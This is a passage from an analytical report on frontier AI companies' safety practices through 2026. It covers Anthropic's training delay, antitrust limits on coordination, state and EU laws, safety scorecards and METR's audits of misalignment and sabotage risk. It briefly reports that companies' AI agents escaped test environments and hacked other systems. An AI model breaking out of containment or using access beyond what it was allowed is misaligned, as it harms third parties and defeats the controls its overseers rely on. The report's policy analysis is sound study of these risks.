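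Mowshowitz had concluded from the filing that Anthropic wouldn't slow down alone, but he also thought the company was understating its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Five weeks later, Anthropic delayed its next model without waiting for anyone else. He seems to have been right about the understatement, and therefore too pessimistic about whether Anthropic would ever slow down alone.

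### The announcements of November 30

In his second essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining (the first stage of training) for its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic would use the time to better protect the models' weights and improve their alignment. He said that no safety incident had caused the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if progress by January was unsatisfactory.

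*Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improved. It had moved dozens of technical staff from improving capabilities to alignment, security and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others. It would also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using that model for research on making future models more capable.

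Anthropic's own framework probably didn't require the delay. The company had said a few weeks earlier that it had met its threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up research. But meeting it required a delay only if Anthropic had a clear lead, or if every close competitor could show that it had contained the risk of catastrophe. Amodei wrote that US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and few people would say that all of Anthropic's competitors have contained the risk.

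A six-week delay could be expensive. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, 45% more than three months earlier. If all of this growth came from new models, and every future model arrived six weeks late, revenue would run about 16% below what it would otherwise be (1 − 1/1.45^(6/13) ≈ 0.16), or $2.7 billion in a quarter as large as the third. The real cost is probably much lower, since Anthropic can keep improving and selling its existing models. But the delay is still a more costly signal than holding back Claude was in 2022, when hardly anyone knew what a chatbot would earn.

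Investors didn't seem to mind the delay. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day. The rise may have had other causes, but it makes the delay harder to interpret as a sign of caution, because a much less cautious company would also announce a delay if it expected the news to raise its share price. The announcement also came after Anthropic's initial public offering had raised $81 billion on November 19, so it couldn't reduce that sum.

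Outsiders can't easily check the delay. A reader of the LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the next weeks on later training stages anyway. Another reader expected a whistleblower to expose such a trick. Anthropic would also be taking a legal risk, since shareholders can sue a listed company that misleads them about an important product. The embedded evaluators are probably the best check, if they have access to the training plans and may publish what they find. The pause on general releases is easier to observe because customers notice when no new model appears, although Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 only three weeks earlier.

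The 14-day wait slows research only slightly. If a new model makes research 30% faster than its predecessor did, using the old model for another 14 days loses about three days of progress (14 × (1 − 1/1.3) ≈ 3.2). The wait is more useful for testing a model before it starts helping to build the next one than for slowing research. Amodei called it an experiment and said the wait might get longer.

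Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own essay later that day. They proposed shared safety standards for increasingly powerful models and adjustable limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. These principles require nothing of OpenAI until somebody sets the limits, and outsiders have nothing to check yet. OpenAI had already delayed training in September, but Anthropic didn't present its own delay as a response to that one. Google DeepMind, by contrast, credited self-improvement for a leap in Gemini's abilities the day before Amodei's essay. By December 5 apparently no rival had announced a delay to match Anthropic's, though five days is a short time to change a training schedule.

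### The case against the companies

Critics of the July statement accused the signatories of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. They also called the signatories naive about China and asked why an industry that wanted to slow down didn't just do it.

The accusation of regulatory capture is plausible because large AI companies have an interest in restricting open weights. A free model that is nearly as good as Claude limits what Anthropic can charge. Anthropic could comply with a law that required every developer to monitor its users or withdraw a dangerous model, but the developer of an open-weight model couldn't. Paperwork also burdens small companies more. If compliance cost $10 million a year, that would be 2% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million, but 0.02% for one that earns $50 billion.

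Small companies have also had less say in the rules. In August the White House met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others to discuss regulating frontier models. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reports that smaller laboratories were unhappy that the government was keeping the resulting framework private.

Amodei answers that the laws Anthropic supports exempt smaller companies. California's and New York's laws apply their requirements to developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue. Lawfare notes that start-ups dispute whether such exemptions spare them the burden. A better reply is that limiting how fast frontier models advance would mostly restrict the companies asking for the limit, since the best open-weight models are some months behind. The suspicion of self-interest is therefore stronger when a large company proposes rules on who may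 release weights than when it proposes limits on its own research. A self-interested company can still be right that nobody can recall a model once it has been downloaded.

A commenter on StanislavKrym's post suggested why Anthropic doesn't stop on its own. Anthropic might think, for example, that AI has an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic develops it quickly, but only a 60% chance if someone else does. It would then believe that stopping alone makes the world less safe, while slowing everyone down makes it safer. The reasoning is valid, but it depends on Anthropic's belief that it would develop AI more safely than others. If OpenAI believes the same about itself, both companies will keep going and think they are acting responsibly.

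The objection about China applies more to long delays than to short ones. Amodei says US companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. With a lead that size, a six-week delay would use up an eighth to a quarter of it. A year's delay would use up all of it unless China also slowed down, which is why his plan includes global coordination and continued export controls.

On November 18, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement accuses the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The organizers also pointed to Anthropic's February decision to drop its unilateral commitment to pause. The signatories included the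 computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark.

The accusation of racing is mostly accurate. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as making self-improvement the core of Anthropic's business plan, and a 14-day wait hardly changes that. The delay partly answers the complaint about pausing, because Anthropic postponed a model without first getting a promise from its rivals. But Anthropic can end this delay whenever it likes, whereas its original policy required it to stop until its safeguards were ready. The statement doesn't show that Anthropic is less safe than its competitors, several of which have promised less.

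### Why the companies can't simply agree

US antitrust law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to delay their next models by six months, their customers would have to use older products in the meantime, and a court might treat this like any other agreement to restrict supply. Good intentions are an unreliable defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, even though the society argued that price competition would endanger the public.

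The rule also protects safety in some cases, because competitors allowed to set safety standards together might agree to lower them. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the large carmakers of conspiring to hold back equipment that reduced pollution.

On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). The plaintiffs face a serious obstacle because courts usually require evidence of an actual agreement, and similar public statements aren't enough. But antitrust plaintiffs who win can collect three times their losses, so even a weak case gives company lawyers a reason to discourage talks about a slowdown.

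This law prevents the easiest solution to the matching game in the earlier example. At L = 2, each company wants to stay strict if the other does, so exchanging credible promises would be enough to keep both strict. But a promise like "we will delay if you will" creates legal risk. Anthropic and OpenAI instead announced their delays separately, and neither could count on the other to follow.

Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said safety work needn't wait for one. Each may be right about a different kind of cooperation. Companies can probably share jailbreak techniques and develop common tests without an exemption, but an agreement on how fast to train models is much riskier legally. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption but welcomed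 guidance from regulators.

The White House accord, which asks the companies to meet regularly about safety standards, doesn't remove this antitrust risk. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court ruled that price-fixing was illegal even though officials had known about it and gone along with it. Companies may, however, jointly ask Congress for a law, even one that would reduce competition, and that law could impose the slower pace they might not be allowed to arrange among themselves.

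### Laws that bind every large seller

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious safety incidents within 15 days. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), New York's version takes effect on January 1, 2027, and sets a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of these companies, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

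The state laws regulate what companies disclose much more than what they sell. California can fine a company for breaking its own published framework, but the company decides how strict the framework is. This gives companies a reason to make vague promises, which are harder to break than precise ones. Audits will have the same weakness if auditors check only whether a company kept its promises.

The fines are also small. New York's fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, which Anthropic earned about every eight minutes in the third quarter. These laws probably work mainly through publicity and by protecting employees who report a broken promise.

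The EU's AI Act goes further. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test and secure them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their sale and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). At Anthropic's third-quarter revenue rate, 3% of a year's revenue would be about $2 billion.

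It is less clear whether the Act covers what happens before a product goes on sale. By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they contain and test their models, after the companies' agents escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026) also reports that some lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers such testing. If they are right, the law doesn't apply to some of the year's most serious accidents. The Commission seems to disagree, since it planned to open formal investigations of both companies, according to a December 4 Bloomberg report relayed by Reuters.

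The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that the draft would also place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, while Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. None of the three is law.

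| Choice | State laws | EU AI Act | SAFE AI Act's liability rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content rules | Not covered | A few bans, such as on tools that undress people | Not covered if the user intended the harm |
| Testing | Published frameworks, plus audits in Illinois | Required for the most capable models | Encouraged, because accidents would cost more |
| Release date | Not covered | The Commission can restrict sales | Encourages waiting when a model seems unsafe |
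| Form of access | Open weights allowed | Open weights allowed, with security duties for the most capable models | Encourages access that the company can withdraw |
| Agents' autonomy | Incident reports | Incident reports and a duty to reduce serious risks | Covered directly |
| Customers | Not covered | Some banned uses, but military use is exempt | Mostly not covered |

These measures mainly deal with catastrophes and accidents, where the companies' own frameworks were already strictest. None of them would have settled the Pentagon dispute, and the state laws would have done little about Grok's images.

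Amodei's five principles for a federal law would cover more of the development process. Companies would have to assess risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies, or organizations they license, would test models, and evaluators would work inside the companies. The law would also limit the speed of self-improvement and block the training or release of models whose safeguards hadn't kept up with their abilities. Amodei wants the law to be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states could be stricter in most areas. Companies would still largely set their own content rules and choose their own customers.

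Strict liability would make an AI company pay for harm its model causes even if the company took reasonable care, as many US courts already require of people who use explosives. Legislators wouldn't need to know which safeguards are best, and victims wouldn't have to prove that the company was careless. The ordinary negligence rule requires that proof, which is hard to get when victims can't see how a company trained or tested its model.

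In the two-company example, suppose a loose product does harm worth 5 to other people. If victims recover 10% of this, L is 0.5 and both companies loosen. If strict liability raises the share to 60%, L is 3 and both stay strict without an agreement. Strict liability could apply to all six choices if it covered misuse as well as accidents, but the SAFE AI Act's version doesn't cover both.

Strict liability can't make a company pay more than it and its insurers have, and it may do little about harm from open-weight models. A victim would have to trace the harm to a particular model, which someone may have altered after downloading it, and then collect from a developer that might be small or in another country.

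## What the scorecards and audits measured, 2023 to 2026

Company documents and news reports tend to record dramatic events. Scorecards apply the same questions to many companies, and audits let outsiders check one company's claims against its internal evidence. Both can help show whether standards rose or fell, but not why they changed.

### Four editions of the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, Max Tegmark's campaign group, has graded AI companies on safety four times since December 2024. For the July 2026 edition of its *AI Safety Index*, staff collected evidence on 37 indicators, such as whether a company lets outsiders test its models before release. Seven outside experts then graded nine companies in six areas, weighting the indicators as they saw fit. The institute averaged their grades on a scale from 0 for an F to 4 for an A.

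The earlier scores below come from the *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), the July edition of the *AI Safety Index* (2025) and the *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025).

| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.13 | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 1.32 | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.55 | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 0.65 | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
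| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | 1.11 | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| xAI | 0.75 | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | – | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Mistral | – | – | – | 0.33 |

In the July 2026 scorecard, Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+ with a score of 2.66, and Mistral received an F with a score of 0.33. OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C, although its score dropped by only 0.03. xAI's score fell much more, by about half a grade, and Meta's rose by about a fifth of a grade.

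Small score changes between editions mean little, because the number of indicators went from 42 to 33, 35 and then 37, and the panel changed too. If one of seven reviewers is a full grade stricter than the person they replaced, the average falls by 0.14, which is more than any of the top three companies moved between the last two editions. Those two editions are still the best to compare, because 35 of the 37 indicators stayed the same. The large gains between the first two editions are harder to interpret because the institute had redesigned the index.

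Disclosure also affects the scores. Meta answered the institute's survey in 2026 but not in late 2025, while xAI did the reverse, and their scores changed the most among US companies. Answering the survey counts as an indicator, and the answers provide evidence for other indicators, so part of the fall in xAI's score may be due to its not answering. The scandal over Grok's images of undressed people could hardly lower xAI's grade for current harms, which was already an F.

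The reviewers raised Anthropic's safety framework grade from C+ to B-, although one of them wrote in the same edition that the company's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The 2024 index had a separate indicator for promises to pause. Later editions replaced it with four broader indicators based on the work of SaferAI, a non-profit that rates risk management, so a more detailed procedure can now make up for a weaker promise. The grades alone therefore don't show the most important change in these frameworks, which is the weakening of promises to pause.

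The index's written findings say that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own, and that some made their pledges depend on competitors. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a durable replacement. Anyone can check the changes to the pledges in the companies' own documents, without trusting the index's grades. The index also says that such conditions encourage "a collective race to the bottom", but that is an interpretation.

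The Future of Life Institute isn't neutral about this question. Tegmark said of the July 2025 results that "self-regulation simply isn't working" and called for binding law. The institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) says in its summary that competitive pressure may reward profit over safety, and that the index is meant to counter this through companies' reputations. Companies score higher on one indicator if they endorse a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. The institute's views probably lower everyone's grades more than they change the ranking, though they may help Anthropic somewhat, because another indicator gives companies credit when their leaders talk publicly about catastrophic risks.

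The index may also have had some of its intended effect. In July 2025 only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy, and the institute urged Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta to do the same. A year later, only Anthropic of the four had done so. This is a small race to the top, although California's new whistleblower protections may also have influenced Anthropic.

### Promises kept and information published

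Researchers scored twelve companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the Canadian company Cohere scored lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A framework that combined the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, and most companies would score close to that if they routinely copied one another's strictest rules. Their scores are much lower, so companies have copied the idea of having a framework much more readily than the strict rules within it.

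In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues examined whether 16 companies had kept the eight promises that the White House began collecting in July 2023. They turned the promises into 30 yes-or-no questions and searched for answers in what each company had published by the end of 2024. OpenAI scored 83% and Apple 13%, and the average was 54%. Apple had much less time than the first group because it signed a year later, in July 2024.

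A zero in this study can mean that a company did nothing or published nothing. The difference matters most for model weight security, where the average score was 17% and 11 companies scored zero, because a company may have good reasons to keep its security measures secret. The study also has no earlier scores for comparison, and it can't show what the companies would have done without the promises.

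The six highest scorers were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, most of which compete directly to build the best models. They still disclosed more than companies further from the frontier. This doesn't show that competition helped, because the six are also large, closely watched and members of the same industry safety group, the Frontier Model Forum.

Researchers at Stanford and other universities have measured AI companies' transparency since 2023 with 100 indicators on matters such as training data and safety tests. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024 and then fell to 41 in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). The researchers had changed the indicators and made several of them harder to satisfy, so the drop is not strong evidence of falling standards.

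They had also added four companies with low scores: DeepSeek with 32, Alibaba with 26, and xAI and the image company Midjourney with 14 each. Without these four, the 2025 average would have been about 50. Their addition therefore accounts for roughly half of the apparent drop, and the harder questions account for some of the rest. Changes in individual companies' scores are more informative. Meta lost 29 points and Mistral 37, while most of the other companies that declined lost fewer than 10, so the harder questions alone probably don't explain their declines.

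Companies also became less willing to take part. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that researchers contacted 23 companies and scored 13. Only 30% of those contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before. This rate doesn't depend on how hard the questions were, but the researchers contacted a different set of companies each year.

Companies that sell mainly to other businesses were considerably more transparent than the rest. This fits the idea that customers can raise standards when they can check what they buy. It could also mean these companies had fewer secrets to protect, since most don't build the strongest models.

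### What auditors could see

METR has gained much deeper access to AI companies since 2025. METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage, reading unredacted drafts and obtaining further evidence from the company. METR (2026) did a similar review for Claude Opus 4.6 in March. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the agents they use internally.

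In one of these reviews, in May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported its conclusion that the risk from automated AI research was very low.

Three METR researchers assessed Anthropic's next report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They agreed, as a best guess, that misaligned models posed a low risk of catastrophe as of July. But they thought the risk was low mainly because the models weren't capable enough, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

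The three reviewers described their review as relatively lightweight. They relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, although it removed nothing.

On October 15 Anthropic announced a stronger arrangement. 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that the company gave six METR staff nearly the same access as its own risk assessment team and kept no veto over the publication of their risk analysis. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) followed three weeks later and drew on extensive internal data. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but it thought the July models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

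On the same day, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), its own study of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR reports that Anthropic said it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Avoiding a faster race is a reasonable safety motive, but the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead, and outsiders can't tell how much each motive contributed.

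Successive audits can also be hard to compare because the thresholds change. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists two thresholds adopted since the previous report, one for automated research and one for novel biological and chemical weapons. A later model that stays below a new threshold isn't necessarily safer than an earlier model that crossed the old one.

### Five explanations and what each predicts

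Many experts believe that competition makes AI more dangerous. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 AI risks over the next five years. Competitive dynamics tied for the most severe, scoring 3.49 out of 5, and the experts on average estimated a 16.6% chance of catastrophic harm from it. These ratings and estimates are opinions about future danger, and the category includes races between governments, so the survey can't show why a particular company changed its rules.

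A good test would compare two similar companies, only one of which faced a new and more permissive rival. Nobody has run this experiment. The alternative is to work out what each explanation predicts.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Competition | A company loosens after a rival gains from doing so, mostly where customers notice, and mentions the rival in private documents |
| Political change | US companies loosen together after the change of government in January 2025, mostly on political speech and military work |
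| Learning that early refusals were excessive | Companies refuse fewer harmless requests but just as many harmful ones, whatever rivals do |
| More capable models | Models judge requests better, and companies add restrictions as dangerous abilities appear |
| Legal deadlines | Companies publish documents just before a deadline, even if they had done little until then, and avoid promises they could be fined for breaking |

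Refusals began falling too early for political change to have started the decline. GPT-3.5 was already refusing far fewer harmless prompts by January 2024, and xAI and Mistral were selling permissive products in 2023. Politics better explains why companies emphasized politically sensitive topics in early 2025. OpenAI published its rules on "intellectual freedom" about three weeks after the new president took office, and Meta soon advertised that Llama showed less political bias.

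Companies learned that their models were refusing too many harmless requests, which explains much of the fall in those refusals, particularly at companies that added stricter filters for biological weapons at the same time. This can't explain why OpenAI gave some testers less than a week with o3, or why Google sped up its ethics reviews, because discovering that a model refuses too often gives a company no reason to test less.

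Most of the new restrictions in 2026 came about because models had become more capable. This may also help explain why companies abandoned pledges to pause, since such a pledge barely constrains a company until its models approach the threshold. But greater danger is itself a reason to keep the pledge, and Anthropic's justification for dropping its own pledge depended on what competitors would do.

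Legal deadlines are a plausible explanation for the published frameworks. The Future of Life Institute notes that five companies published or updated fuller frameworks as US and EU deadlines approached, though these often lacked measurable thresholds. California's law also gives companies a reason to avoid firm promises, and Anthropic dropped its pledge about eight weeks after the law took effect. Anthropic gave competition as its reason, but legal caution could have contributed.

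### Thirteen moves and what rivals did

The table lists well-documented moves and shows whether rivals did something similar and whether anyone gave competition as a reason. Rivals that made similar moves weren't necessarily imitating.

| Move | Direction | Similar move by rivals | How soon | Competition given as a reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI withholds GPT-2, February 2019 | Stricter | Several developers stage their releases | About 6 months | No |
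| Stability AI releases Stable Diffusion's weights, August 2022 | Looser | OpenAI opens DALL-E 2 to everyone | 5 weeks | No |
| OpenAI releases ChatGPT, November 2022 | Looser | Google speeds up reviews and accepts more risk | Within 8 weeks | Yes, inside Google |
| Anthropic publishes a safety framework, September 2023 | Stricter | OpenAI, then Google DeepMind | 3 and 8 months | No |
| OpenAI holds back Voice Engine, March 2024 | Stricter | None at ElevenLabs, which keeps selling voice cloning | – | No |
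| Anthropic broadens its competitor clause, October 2024 | Looser | Five companies adopt related clauses | 4 to 6 months | Rivals' models, but not lost sales |
| OpenAI relaxes rules on sensitive topics, February 2025 | Looser | Meta advertises fewer refusals | 7 weeks | Not publicly, though Brin's memo at Google did |
| xAI launches Spicy mode for images and video, August 2025 | Looser | OpenAI announces erotica, then shelves it | About 10 weeks | Altman denied chasing usage |
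| xAI lets X users undress people in photographs, December 2025 | Looser | None by a major rival | – | No |
| Anthropic drops its general pledge to pause, February 2026 | Looser | OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta also weaken pledges | OpenAI had moved first | Yes |
| Anthropic refuses the Pentagon's terms, February 2026 | Stricter | OpenAI signs, then adds a limit on surveillance | Days | No |
| Anthropic limits access to Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Stricter | OpenAI limits GPT-5.4-Cyber to vetted users | 1 week | No |
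| Anthropic delays its next model, November 2026 | Stricter | None announced by December 5 | – | No |

The list is a selection, so the proportion of moves that rivals matched means little. Short gaps between moves are also weak evidence that one prompted the other when moves are frequent. Suppose a company's rivals together make 26 notable moves a year at random times. A change that the company makes for unrelated reasons then has about a 63% chance of coming within two weeks after a rival's move (1 − e⁻¹ ≈ 0.63). Timing was more informative in 2022, when major releases were rarer.

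Google's response to ChatGPT therefore remains the strongest case, because it followed an unusual event and Google's own presentation linked the two.

But a company's stated reason isn't proof. Companies that loosen a product's rules prefer to credit better filters, which makes competition look less important than it is. A company that weakens a safety pledge has an incentive to overstate competition's role, because blaming less careful rivals is less embarrassing than admitting the pledge had become expensive. Anthropic's explanation in February 2026 is therefore weaker evidence than Google's presentation, which Google didn't write for the public.

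Better evidence might come from courts, which can force companies to produce internal messages, as in New Mexico's case against Meta. Researchers could also compare products within one company. If competition is the cause, Google should loosen its rules most for products that are losing users and least for those with no serious rival. If politics or learning is the cause, the changes should be much more even across products.

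### How the six choices changed

Content rules diverged. Most large companies now refuse fewer harmless and politically awkward requests, and they have added filters for weapons and hacking. xAI allowed much more sexual content than its rivals, while OpenAI shelved its plans for such content and Meta restricted teenagers' access to its AI characters.

**Testing** became shorter but more open to outsiders. OpenAI gave some of o3's testers far less time than it had given GPT-4's. Competition is a plausible cause, since both OpenAI's staff and outside testers blamed the rush to launch. Experiments that measure how much a model helps people do something dangerous also became rarer. In July 2025 the institute credited Anthropic with the only such trials on biological risk, and a year later it found that no company had run any on the main models it graded. Meanwhile, METR's access grew from reading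 drafts to working inside a company.

From late 2022 to 2025, AI companies moved release dates earlier. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI held back or delayed some of their most dangerous models. Growing capabilities, accidents and government pressure explain this reversal better than competition does.

Anthropic and OpenAI have tightened access to their strongest models and now reserve some abilities for vetted customers. Other companies still release open-weight models, so the gap between the most and least restrictive companies has widened.

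Companies now sell agents that do more without asking permission, although they have also added monitoring. Better models and customers' demand for finished work would have led to some of this added autonomy even without close rivals.

According to the institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military uses and gradually reversed this between 2024 and 2026. The reversals began before the 2025 change of government, so politics can't fully explain them. Anthropic kept two firm limits, but reviewers still criticized its "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to a strike on a school in Minab that killed many civilians. Amodei said he didn't know how the military had used Claude in that strike. A supplier needs to see how customers use its model to know whether they are respecting its limits.
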